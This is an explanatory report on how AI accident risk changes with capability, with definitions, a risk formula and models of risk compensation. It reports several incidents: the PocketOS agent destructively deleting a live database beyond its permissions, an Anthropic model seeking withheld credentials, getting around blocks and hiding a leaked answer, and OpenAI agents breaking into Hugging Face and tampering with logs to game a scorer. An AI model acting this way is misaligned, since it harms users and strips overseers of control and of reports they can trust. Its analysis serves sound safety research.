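# How the risk of AI accidents changes with capability

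## What counts as an AI accident

An AI accident is harm that an artificial intelligence system causes through error, unreliability or misjudgment, and that no developer, user or system intended. For example, a self-driving car might hit a pedestrian it failed to detect, or a software agent might delete the wrong files. Accidents differ from intent-based dangers, in which a person or an AI system aims at the harm or knowingly accepts it as a means to something else. The intent may be a person's, as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam messages (misuse), or the AI system's own, if training has given it a goal its developers didn't want.

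Nobody has settled how the risk of accidents changes as AI systems become more capable. A more capable system may make fewer errors on any given task, but people may respond by giving it more tasks, choosing tasks in which more can go wrong, and checking the results less often. Total harm could then fall for a time and later rise, which would make its relationship to capability non-monotone. This possibility matters for regulation because a capability limit, which bans building or deploying any system above a set level of capability, works well only if risk crosses the tolerance (the highest level of risk that a decision-maker accepts) once and in one direction.

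### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands or logging in to online services, rather than only returning text. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming agent, with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote on X that a single call to the cloud provider Railway removed the database and its backups in nine seconds, as Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

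The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when a problem with credentials stopped it. According to Crane, whose post the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of reported harms) reproduces in part, it then tried "entirely on its own initiative" to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. Techzine described why the deletion did so much damage. The agent used an access key that was meant for a narrow purpose but had broad permissions across Railway. Railway's programming interface did not require confirmation before deleting the volume, which also held the backups. The newest other restore point was months old.

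Rental firms lost reservations and new signups, and some could not find the records of customers who had come to pick up a car. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from recent months, but Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored it by 27 April, apparently in full (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

This case shows the differences between several properties that people often confuse. *Capability* is the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete at least some of the time. The agent was capable enough to work in a codebase, respond to a fault and operate a cloud platform. A much weaker system would probably have stopped at the credentials problem and done no damage. *Reliability* is how consistently a system completes the tasks it can complete, and how limited the harm is when it fails. An agent that repairs the same kind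 of fault correctly 999 times and wrecks a database on the next attempt is highly capable, but it may still be too unreliable for the job because that one failure is so large.

*Access* means the tools, permissions and data that a system can act on in a given use. It is part of the set-up, so it can change while the model stays the same. If this agent's key had worked only on the staging copy, the agent could not have touched the live data. *Autonomy* is how much a system does before a person approves or checks its actions. After meeting the obstacle, this agent went ahead with the deletion without anyone's approval.

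*Supervision* is the human or automatic checking that catches errors before they do harm. The agent had safety rules in writing, but as Techzine pointed out, such rules do not work as enforceable controls. People who deleted something through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface the agent used had no such delay until Railway added one after the accident.

*Stakes* are the loss caused by one uncaught error, in this case the working records of the rental firms that depended on PocketOS. *Exposure* is the number of tasks people give to AI and the stakes of each. A small software company might give AI a few hundred minor jobs a week, nearly all harmless if they go wrong, and occasionally a job where it can access the live database.

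### Four definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, defines accidents broadly as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when people design AI systems poorly. Many of its examples concern a cleaning robot. The definition includes a robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it to avoid vases. It also includes a robot that is rewarded for a tidy room and covers the mess so that its camera no longer detects any. In the second case, the robot competently pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call reward hacking.

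Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, writing for Lawfare in 2019, used "accident" broadly, to cover both accidental system failures and systems that behave in unintended ways. Their usage doesn't require bad design, so it also covers a well-built system that fails in a situation nobody could have foreseen. They were mainly interested in harms that are neither accidents nor misuse, such as AI's potentially destabilising effects on nuclear deterrence, which can arise while every system works as its owner wishes. To capture these harms, they proposed a structural perspective, which considers how a technology shapes the environment in which people make decisions. For example, a technology may make competition look like a winner-take-all race, or force people to choose between safety and performance.

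Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant the structural perspective to complement the other two, so more than one can apply to the same event. In the post that Live Science quoted, Crane took a structural view of his own loss, writing that the industry was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building the architecture to make those connections safe.

The distinction that narrows accidents the most comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), although the paper does not set out to define them. Christiano calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Such a system can still misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or lack some fact about the operator's preferences. More knowledge would fix these errors without making the system more aligned. The robot that hides the mess does not belong in this class, because its problem is what it is trying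 to do. The class does include a case that few people would think of as an accident, in which an aligned system tries to build an aligned successor and builds an unaligned one by mistake.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, where the system did not know that the outputs would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. If the system knows about the harm and goes ahead against the developer's intent, they classify the case as misalignment, which they discuss far more than mistakes. The words "short" and "directly" also exclude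 harm that accumulates slowly or results from the actions of many parties.

The table below applies each definition to five cases. Some entries are interpretations, since none of these writers had all five cases in mind.

| Case | Amodei and colleagues | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Christiano | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes live data on a wrong assumption | Accident | Accident | Error | Mistake |
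| A system does harm by earning its reward in a way that defeats the purpose | Accident | Accident | Failure of alignment | Misalignment if it knows of the harm, otherwise a mistake |
| Small errors add up to serious harm over years | Accident, if the design was poor | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | Error | Outside "mistakes" |
| An aligned system builds an unaligned successor by mistake | Accident, if the design was poor | Accident | Error by the builder | Outside "mistakes", since the harm is indirect |
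| Several systems work as their owners wish and together bring on a crisis | Not an accident | Structural risk | Not covered | Structural risk |

This report uses "accident" to mean harm that results from error and that no person or system was aiming at, which falls between these definitions. Like Christiano's distinction, it excludes the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. It is wider than DeepMind's category because it includes harm that builds up slowly and harm that a system causes despite having some sign of the danger available to it.

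It is useful to exclude harm caused by wrong goals from the definition of "accident". If the term covers everything developers did not intend, the claim that accidents get worse with capability follows almost directly from the familiar worry about powerful systems with bad goals. That claim needs separate examination for systems that pursue the intended goal but make mistakes.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It treats accidents as a "risk amplifier" rather than a separate category, alongside competitive pressure and corporate indifference. Amplifiers make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. This classification fits an error that makes some further disaster possible better than it fits the PocketOS incident, where nobody misused the agent, there is no sign that it had a conflicting goal, and the error did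 the harm directly.

### When a system breaks its own rules

The PocketOS agent acted against its instructions. When asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had acted on unverified assumptions and taken a destructive step that nobody had requested. A case can still count as an accident when the agent knowingly breaks a rule, just as a driver who deliberately speeds can hit a cyclist by accident. Losing the live data did not help with the agent's task, and no published account suggests that the agent was trying to cause that loss.

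The agent's confession is weak evidence either way. A language model writes a confession afterward from the record of the session, and it can write a fluent one whether or not it accurately describes what caused the action.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in April 2026 to a limited group of partners. A system card is a developer's own account of a model's abilities and the tests it underwent. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, much as a skilled mountaineering guide may lead clients into more danger than a novice would. Most of the worrying incidents involved the model taking what Anthropic called reckless measures on difficult tasks.

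Anthropic calls a model's behaviour reckless when the model appears to ignore safety-related constraints on its actions, whether those constraints are stated or common sense. The company uses the term loosely and does not generally mean to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning or assessment of risk. Criminal law uses a stricter definition, which depends on whether the person was aware of the risk. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Because Anthropic's term describes only conduct, it covers behaviour that could be either reckless or merely negligent in a person.

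In one incident, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation job, and it also shut down all other users' similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, an early version posted an internal user's technical material on a public page, against the user's intent. On other occasions, early versions searched for credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, or tried to get around a block that they had just acknowledged was appropriate.

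Anthropic's researchers then examined the model's internal activity during such episodes. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's activity into "features" that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and a tool that translates the activity into sentences. Features for security risk, rule violation or concealment were often active while the model took unwanted actions, even when its written reasoning showed no clear sign that it was aware of these things.

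If this amounts to knowledge of harm, DeepMind's definition would move many of these incidents from mistakes to misalignment. But most of this evidence concerns whether the model represented a rule or a risk, which is different from representing a harm that is about to happen. In one search for credentials, both methods indicated that the model had registered its actions as possibly unsafe or over a boundary, but neither gave clear evidence that it had registered them as wrong. In the case of the acknowledged block, a feature for policy violation was active, yet the rendered sentences described the workaround as legitimate.

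The results of Anthropic's causal experiments also fit poor judgment better than a hidden aim. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action and had the model continue from there many times. Destructive actions were generally less likely when the model first reasoned in writing. In one case where the model was searching for credentials, it tended to stop and refuse when the researchers strengthened an internal feature for unsafe and risky code. In some other settings, strengthening the feature moderately made the unwanted action more likely, and only strengthening it further led to refusal. An internal representation of danger can therefore accompany an action, make it more likely or make it less likely.

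Anthropic was fairly confident that in these incidents the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. That conclusion rests on selected episodes from early versions and on a rendering tool that may invent details, and it comes from a developer studying its own product. Anthropic said the final version did much better, but reported in June 2026 that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

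The incidents that Anthropic calls reckless fall into two groups when classified by the harm in each. The lost evaluation jobs and the published material are accidents, since stopping one job did not require stopping anybody else's. The searches for credentials belong with the intent-based dangers, even if their purpose was as innocent as fixing a bug, because the model pursued its task by obtaining what staff had withheld.

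One episode began as an accident and ended in deliberate concealment. The model had been told not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and brought up the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests a real slip. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious.

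The Institute for Security and Technology sorts the same material differently. Its paper *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* maps the system card's findings, including the surplus job shutdowns, onto a framework for monitoring loss of control. This makes sense for people looking for early warnings, because a model that ignores limits in small matters may do so in large ones. Anyone estimating how often AI systems cause harm by error would have to separate the two kinds again.

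### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked in isolation, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

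The purpose of the break-in is disputed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer, the program that marked their answers, worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents had developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, in some cases by trying to tamper with logs.

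The break-in is an accident in the wide sense used by Amodei and colleagues or by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, because OpenAI did not want it to happen. It is not an accident in the narrower sense, because the agents used the intrusion as a means to their goal, whether that was to get the solutions or to learn how the scorer worked, and intruding into another company's systems is itself a harm. The dispute over their motive therefore doesn't change the classification, but it matters a good deal for prevention. METR has urged AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment gave rise to them.

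The intrusion into Hugging Face could also be considered an accident. The agents were taking a hacking test, and some of them may have treated Hugging Face as part of it. If so, they intruded because they misjudged where the test ended, which is the kind of error that makes an accident. But at least one agent had enough information to judge differently. It described another agent's activity as malicious and took no part, according to reasoning quoted on the forum LessWrong by a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

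One agent's refusal does not show what hundreds of other agents had noticed. The investigators had six days and access that a critic in the same discussion called extremely restrictive, so they could hardly have found out for each agent. On balance, the evidence still favours an intent-based danger, because the effort was coordinated, lasted for days and aimed to get a scorer to pass work that it should have rejected.

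### Negligence and structure

Some researchers object to the very division between accidents and misuse. One is David Krueger, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently unless regulation stops them, as he would with any technology whose harms fall largely on others.

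He argues that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom did know. Calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the harm, when hardly anybody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a small risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. In his view, most existential risk from AI is structural in this way, like climate change, and the two labels hide that.

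Several readers answered that people blame one another for accidents all the time. Rohin Shah, whose later classification at DeepMind appears above, said that everyone calls the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, yet people blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was more likely than "accident" to let individuals off, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes noted that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame.

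Byrnes also said he needs the distinction because newcomers who hear about AI catastrophes tend to assume that someone must have ordered them, and keep assuming it after many corrections. Rob Bensinger, another participant, divides the cases by whether the developers intended the bad outcome. On this reading, "accident" describes how the harm came about, and who is to blame is a separate question.

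That answer resolves the complaint about blame, but not the whole objection. Krueger granted that Shah had a good point about the word "structural", and said he mainly opposes treating accidents and misuse as if they covered every risk. He still worries that talk of accidents leads people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when the incentives push all of them towards less caution. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes the related point that sorting risks into accidents and misuse misses the complex and indirect effects of technology.

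The PocketOS case supports this. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a storage volume through the same programming interface. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and were documented as such. The hazard was therefore known, and Railway could be blamed for the missing delay, PocketOS for its backups and the agent's makers for its conduct. Craneّ attributed all three to commercial hurry. The harm still came about through an assumption that the agent did not check.

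### A rule for borderline cases

In the same debate Krueger remarked that "a known side-effect is not an accident," which is true of some side effects and false of others. Airlines know that over enough flights some aircraft will crash, but the crashes are still accidents. Now suppose an AI system floods a valley to fill a reservoir, with an inhabited village marked on its map. It would be odd to call the drowning of the village an accident, even if it contributes nothing to the plan. The airline knows only that some crash will happen at some time, whereas the system is practically certain that its action will drown this village. The Model Penal Code draws its line between knowledge and recklessness at much the same point.

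Classifying a borderline case starts with the harm, before considering which rules the system broke. The case is an accident if the plan would have worked just as well without the harm and neither the system nor any person treated that particular harm as practically certain. It is an intent-based danger if the plan needed the harm, or if a person or the system went ahead while practically certain that it would follow. If an episode involves several harms, each is classified separately. Negligence, warnings and commercial pressure belong in the record because they bear on blame and prevention, but they do not change the classification.

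Most public accounts of incidents lack the evidence needed to apply the rule. For PocketOS, the evidence is a founder's account and a text the agent wrote afterwards, and almost nobody outside the developers can examine a model's internal activity. When the evidence is insufficient to classify a case, the safest course is to estimate accident risk twice, counting the case first as an accident and then as an intent-based danger, and compare the results.

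## How total risk can rise while the error rate falls

The simplest view is that accident risk falls as AI systems become more capable. Ozzie Gooen gives a version of this view in the Delegation Risk framework, an online guide to estimating the cost of handing work to people or machines. He wrote most of the guide with substantial help from Claude (*About This Site*). In *Risk Decomposition*, he rates accident risk as generally falling with capability, because more capable systems make fewer errors and handle more unusual cases. He thinks "defection" risk, the danger that a system works towards something other than its user's interests, may rise.

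Gooen also writes, on the same page, that stakes increase with capability. His arithmetic shows how total risk could then rise even as errors become less likely. *Delegation Risk* defines the risk of delegating a job as the probability of each possible failure multiplied by its damage, added up over all the failures. In one example, an AI system has a 5% chance of deploying buggy code that would cause $20,000 in downtime, which adds $1,000 to the total. A better system that halves that chance would add only $500. But if the owner then puts the better system on a service where a bug costs $60,000, it would add $1,500.

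### The formula

Accident risk over a year, or any other period, is the product of four terms:

R = N × p × m × s

N is the number of tasks people delegate to AI, and p is the chance that a task contains a harmful error, one that will do damage unless somebody catches it. m is the share of these errors that supervision misses, and s is the average loss from each missed error. The result, R, is the expected loss, which is the average yearly loss if the same year could be repeated many times.

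A better system lowers p. To see what happens to the total, compare two periods:

R₂/R₁ = (N₂/N₁) × (p₂/p₁) × (m₂/m₁) × (s₂/s₁)

Total risk rises when the number of tasks (N), the share of errors missed (m) and the stakes (s) together grow by a larger factor than the error rate (p) shrinks. If p halves and N doubles, total risk stays the same, and any loosening of the checks then makes it rise. If p falls by 20% a year while N grows by 10%, s by 10% and m by 5%, total risk rises by about 1.6% a year, because 0.80 × 1.10 × 1.10 × 1.05 is about 1.016.

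The loss s must be the average over uncaught errors, which can be far from the average over all tasks. Suppose a firm delegates 990 tasks in which an error costs $10 and ten in which it costs $100,000. The average task has about $1,010 at stake. If the chance of an uncaught error is 1% in the small tasks, but careful checking keeps it to 0.01% in the large ones, the expected total loss is only about $199. Multiplying the average stakes by the average error rate and the number of tasks would instead give about $10,000. People who check hardest where the stakes are highest can therefore take on some very risky work without adding much to the total expected loss.

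The value of m can mislead in a similar way, because a check reduces only the errors it looks for. Gooen's example includes a checker that catches 99% of malicious code, which cuts that item from $100 to $1. He says the total for the whole system then falls from $1,770 to $671. But that total leaves out the $1,000 for ordinary bugs, which the checker as he describes it doesn't reduce, so the correct figure is $1,671. He warns in *Introduction* that such results are only as good as the estimates behind them, and that the framework's use for AI is largely untested at scale.

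### An invented example

The numbers in the table below are invented. They describe an insurance firm that uses AI to answer routine letters (stages A and B) and then lets it settle claims (stages C, D and E). Each stage uses a better AI system than the one before.

| Stage | Tasks (N) | Harmful errors per task (p) | Share missed (m) | Loss per missed error (s) | Expected loss (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
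| A | 1,000 | 10% | 5% | $100 | $500 |
| B | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | $100 | $100 |
| C | 10,000 | 0.5% | 40% | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| D | 10,000 | 0.05% | 40% | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| E | 10,000 | 0.0005% | 40% | $5,000 | $100 |

Between stages A and B the firm changes only the system, and risk falls in proportion to the error rate. Then the firm trusts the system with claims. By stage C the error rate has fallen by another factor of four, but the firm delegates ten times as many tasks, misses eight times the share of errors and loses fifty times as much on each error it misses. Those three changes alone would multiply the expected loss by 4,000. The lower error rate cuts that to a quarter, so the expected loss is 1,000 times what it was at stage B.

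The increase came from how the firm deployed the better system, not from the system itself. If the firm had used stage C's system for stage B's work, with the same checks, the expected loss would have been $25, a quarter of the stage B figure. Undoing just one of the three deployment changes at stage C would bring the loss down to $10,000 with the old number of tasks, $12,500 with the old checking, or $2,000 with the old stakes. Restoring the old stakes has the largest effect here only because stakes grew the most.

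From stage C onwards, the firm's use of AI stays the same, so risk falls again as the error rate falls. The change in use had raised risk a thousandfold, even after accounting for the better system's lower error rate, so the error rate must fall by a factor of a thousand to bring risk back to $100.

The table leaves out an earlier stage, when a system is not yet good enough to be useful. Such a system has almost no accident risk, however often it errs, because nobody gives it work. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post by an author whom commenters call Phil, makes the same point about aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Accident risk therefore starts near zero and first rises when a technology becomes good enough to use.

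A later rise in total risk is not inevitable. The firm could have stopped at stage B or expanded more slowly than the error rate fell, and it could expand again after stage E. Capability influences these decisions, since nobody would let stage A's system settle claims, but it does not determine them.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a related argument, that people can judge safety only in the context of use. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a system classifies things.) A system with an expected loss of $25 in one use and $100,000 in another is a fair illustration of the paper's slogan, "reliability is not safety". But the paper also calls any system that causes harm unsafe at every level of performance. Both uses are unsafe by that standard, so it doesn't help somebody choose between them. One of the paper's examples is better object detection that makes surveillance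 more effective, which is not an accident risk because the surveillance does what its owner wants.

### Expected loss and the chance of one disaster

Stages B and E have the same expected loss of $100, but the firm would experience them differently. At stage B, it can expect about one missed error a year, costing $100. At stage E, it has a 98% chance that no errors get through and a 2% chance of losing $5,000 or more.

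This difference matters when one loss would be intolerable, as with the failure of a power grid. The question is then how likely it is that at least one disaster happens. If each task has a chance q of ending in disaster, and the tasks are independent of each other, the chance of getting through N tasks without one is (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at one in a million and a million tasks, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. If a better system makes disaster ten times less likely per task, and people respond by delegating a hundred times more tasks, that chance rises to over 99.9%, and the expected number of disasters goes from one to ten. For small q, the chance of at least one disaster depends almost entirely on the product q × N, so risk rises when the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than q shrinks by.

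AI failures may not be independent, because thousands of users may rely on copies of one model. Suppose the million tasks come in blocks of 1,000 that either all fail or all succeed. There are then only 1,000 separate chances of failure, so the probability of any disaster drops from 63% to about 0.1%. The expected number of disasters is still one, because each block that fails causes 1,000 disasters at once.

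*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) argues that generative AI improves the average decision inside organisations but makes rare, extreme losses worse, because employees defer to the same wrong AI outputs and AI-assisted hiring selects people who think alike. Productivity figures would not show this problem because they measure the average. Gooen's *Quick Reference* offers a measure of it called the "entanglement tax", which is the actual risk divided by the risk calculated as if every part failed independently.

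### Why a sensible adopter may accept more accidents

Moving from stage B to stage C can be a reasonable choice for an organisation, even though its accident risk rises a thousandfold. Suppose that AI saves it $2,000 a year at stage B and $150,000 at stage C. After accident losses, it gains $1,900 at stage B and $50,000 at stage C. People make this kind of choice whenever they delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives the example of investors who use a financial adviser despite fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's competence is worth more to them than the conflict of interest costs them. The same reasoning applies to a delegate who makes mistakes.

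*Notes on risk compensation* has a small mathematical model of how far this can go. (Risk compensation is the tendency of people to use a thing more dangerously once it becomes safer.) An AI company decides on C, which stands for how capable a system it builds and how widely it deploys it. Other people have already done an amount S of safety work. The system either causes a catastrophe, which the company values at zero, or it doesn't, in which case the company gets C + k, where k is the value of having no AI at all. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so the company chooses C to maximise

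e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

When S is larger than k, the company's best choice is C = S − k, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is then e^(−(1 − k/S)). If k is positive, meaning that life without AI is better than a catastrophe, this chance *falls* as safety work (S) increases, even though each increase leaves the company better off by its own standards. For example, if k = 1, the company builds nothing at S = 1, so there is no danger. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61% at S = 2 and 47% at S = 4, and it approaches 37% as S grows further.

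The result depends on the benefits of greater capability never running out. Suppose instead that raising C above 3 brings no benefit. Once the company reaches that limit, it has nothing more to gain from taking risks, so it stops offsetting further safety work with greater capability. With S = 10 the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 74%, and with S = 100 it is 97%. Phil expects this U-shape to be typical where benefits have a limit, and gives the example of flying, where passengers would gain little from a more reckless pilot. Stages B to E follow the same pattern, with risk rising while use expands and falling once use stops expanding. Phil thinks that in practice people usually offset only part of a safety gain, partly because they take time to adjust.

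A commenter on the post doubted that the mechanism applied to AI at all. The commenter thought companies were not then holding back because of safety worries, so they had no restraint to relax. Phil largely agreed that this was true at the time, but thought there was a good chance it would change as systems became more dangerous.

Competition strengthens the effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model, built with the political scientist Robert Trager and others, in which rival companies can trade the added safety from a breakthrough for better performance in order to win. This can cancel the breakthrough's entire safety benefit. Risk can also rise overall in the model, but only under assumptions so restrictive that Modeling Cooperation calls this outcome highly unlikely in practice.

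That judgement is about safety breakthroughs and may not apply to gains in capability. A seat belt makes a car safer without making it faster or more useful. A more capable AI system makes fewer errors and can also do more valuable work, so its owner has two reasons to use it more. The response is probably stronger than it would be for a pure safety device, though the models do not show by how much.

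Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes an argument in the other direction. If each extra bit of progress is worth less than the one before, a reasonable developer who weighs safety against usefulness will spend more on safety when they can make progress faster, much as people buy more insurance when they become richer. Redwood Research considers this effect weak in practice.

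These calculations change when someone else bears some of the losses. Suppose AI saves the insurance firm only $70,000 at stage C and causes accident losses of $100,000. If the firm bore the whole loss, it would not go ahead. But if customers bear $60,000 of it without compensation, the firm pays $40,000 and makes a profit of $30,000, while the firm and its customers together are $30,000 worse off. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) applies the same reasoning to developers, who may move money from safety to performance if they do not bear the full risk of their systems. The paper is about misaligned systems, but the incentive is the same for accidents. The problem may be common. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 270 experts, respondents judged that those most vulnerable to AI risks are not those most responsible for addressing them.

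So R is the same whether the benefits justify a rise in accidents or one group is imposing the harm on another.

### Gross and net risk

The formula gives gross risk, which is all the harm that AI accidents cause. People make mistakes too, and if AI takes over their work, their accidents stop. Net risk is gross risk minus the harm that people would have caused without the AI.

Suppose human staff doing the work of stage C would make a harmful error in 1% of claims, and their colleagues would miss 30% of those errors. With 10,000 claims and a loss of $5,000 per missed error, the expected loss would be $150,000. The AI's expected loss of $100,000 is $50,000 lower, even though gross risk has risen a thousandfold since stage B.

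But this comparison assumes that people would have handled all 10,000 claims. If the firm could only have afforded staff for 2,000, human accidents would have cost $30,000, and the AI adds $70,000 to that. The other 8,000 customers would have gone without a service, which may have harmed some of them. Cheap AI tends to increase the amount of work done as well as replace human work, so the comparison has to include how many tasks people would have done without it, as well as how often they err per task.

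Net risk is usually the better guide to whether AI should do a given job. Gross risk still matters to insurers, regulators and others who must prepare for AI accidents or who have a fixed tolerance for disaster. People are also less likely than AI systems to all make the same error at once, so even when the expected losses are equal, using AI may carry a much higher chance of a very large loss.

### When one incident leads to another

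So far the error rate has not depended on what went wrong before. In a long task it often does. A programming agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output of that edit can lead it into a further mistake. If each uncaught error causes r further errors on average, the total becomes

R = N × p × m × s / (1 − m × r)

as long as m × r is below 1. Supervision now counts twice, because catching an error also prevents the errors that would have followed. With r = 2, a missed share of 5% adds about 11% to the total, but a missed share of 40% makes it five times as large.

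*When Should a Human Take Back Control* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a much fuller version of this problem with a Hawkes process. Each incident raises the rate of further incidents by an amount that fades over time, as with earthquakes and aftershocks. A supervisor can leave a project to an autonomous AI or hand it to a human who uses AI suggestions but can check them. Human control costs more, and each handover adds a further cost. The supervisor tries to maximize the project's result minus these costs and a penalty for instability.

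To look for evidence that incidents cluster, the researchers examined two sets of records of AI agents at work. In both sets, they predicted incidents better when they took earlier ones into account. For one set, they tested the predictions on 78 coding sessions containing 52 errors. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it can't establish that one error causes another, because an unusually hard session would also produce several errors close together.

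They then trained supervisors by reinforcement learning in a simulation, varying the cost of human control and how strongly incidents spread. The table gives results for projects that start under AI control.

| Strength of spread | Time under human control | Incidents per project | Time under human control, human cost 25% higher | Incidents per project, human cost 25% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
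| 1.5 × baseline | 73.6% | 5.1 | 64.0% | 5.3 |
| Baseline | 46.4% | 5.4 | 13.7% | 6.2 |
| 0.5 × baseline | 0.9% | 5.6 | 0.5% | 5.6 |

When human control has its normal cost, incidents become more frequent as the AI becomes less prone to cascades, because the supervisor almost stops using human control. The supervisor still does better overall by its own measure, even though the finished project is worse. When human control costs more, incidents rise from 5.3 to 6.2 as the AI gets safer, then fall to 5.6.

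These differences look small because most incidents in the simulation don't come from spreading. Yan and colleagues set a background rate that produces about 4.8 incidents per project, whoever is in charge. When human control has its normal cost, earlier incidents set off about another 0.3 per project at the strongest spread and 0.8 at the weakest. When human control costs more, the figures are about 0.5, 1.4 and 0.8.

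The results depend on three assumptions. The first is that checking slows the spread of incidents but does not prevent the background ones or change how much damage each incident does. The second is that the supervisor learns of every incident in time to react, though in reality a wrong database entry may go unnoticed for months. The third is that the AI does not learn or change during the project. Yan and colleagues trained only one supervisor for each setting, and their error margins do not cover the variation that another round of training might bring.

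The simulation is also narrower than the insurance example. It follows one project of fixed length, and the damage per incident cannot grow. The extra incidents come only from weaker supervision. An owner who responded to a safer AI by starting more projects, or more important ones, would add risks that the simulation leaves out.

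## Whether more capable AI makes fewer errors

The case for falling accident risk depends on p, the chance that a task contains a harmful error. Newer systems usually make fewer errors on the same task. But people usually give better systems longer and harder work, so the error rate they experience is an average over the new mix of tasks.

A more capable AI system can have a higher overall error rate than its predecessor if people use it for longer tasks. In a hypothetical case, one system gets 10% of short tasks and 60% of long ones wrong, so its owner uses it only for short tasks. Its successor gets 2% of short tasks and 20% of long ones wrong, so the owner gives it equal numbers of each. The owner's overall error rate rises from 10% to 11%.

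Most published tests also give only indirect evidence about p, because they measure something slightly different. They count failures, many of which do no harm, such as when an agent gives up and tells the user. An agent can also delete something valuable along the way and still pass a test that checks only its final result.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing a 1,000-step task is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks, it could make only about one error in 100,000 steps.

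An agent that made a tenth as many errors per step would complete 90% of thousand-step tasks. But it would complete only 37% of 10,000-step tasks, so making the tasks ten times longer cancels the improvement.

This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten, only one step in 10,000 ruins the task, and its success rate over 1,000 steps goes back up to 90%. Agents have become better at this. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 runs by a later model. They found that the later model adapted to its mistakes much better, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled in "messier" environments, where they got no clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody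 had pointed them to.

### Time horizons and the half-life model

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from the human time. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

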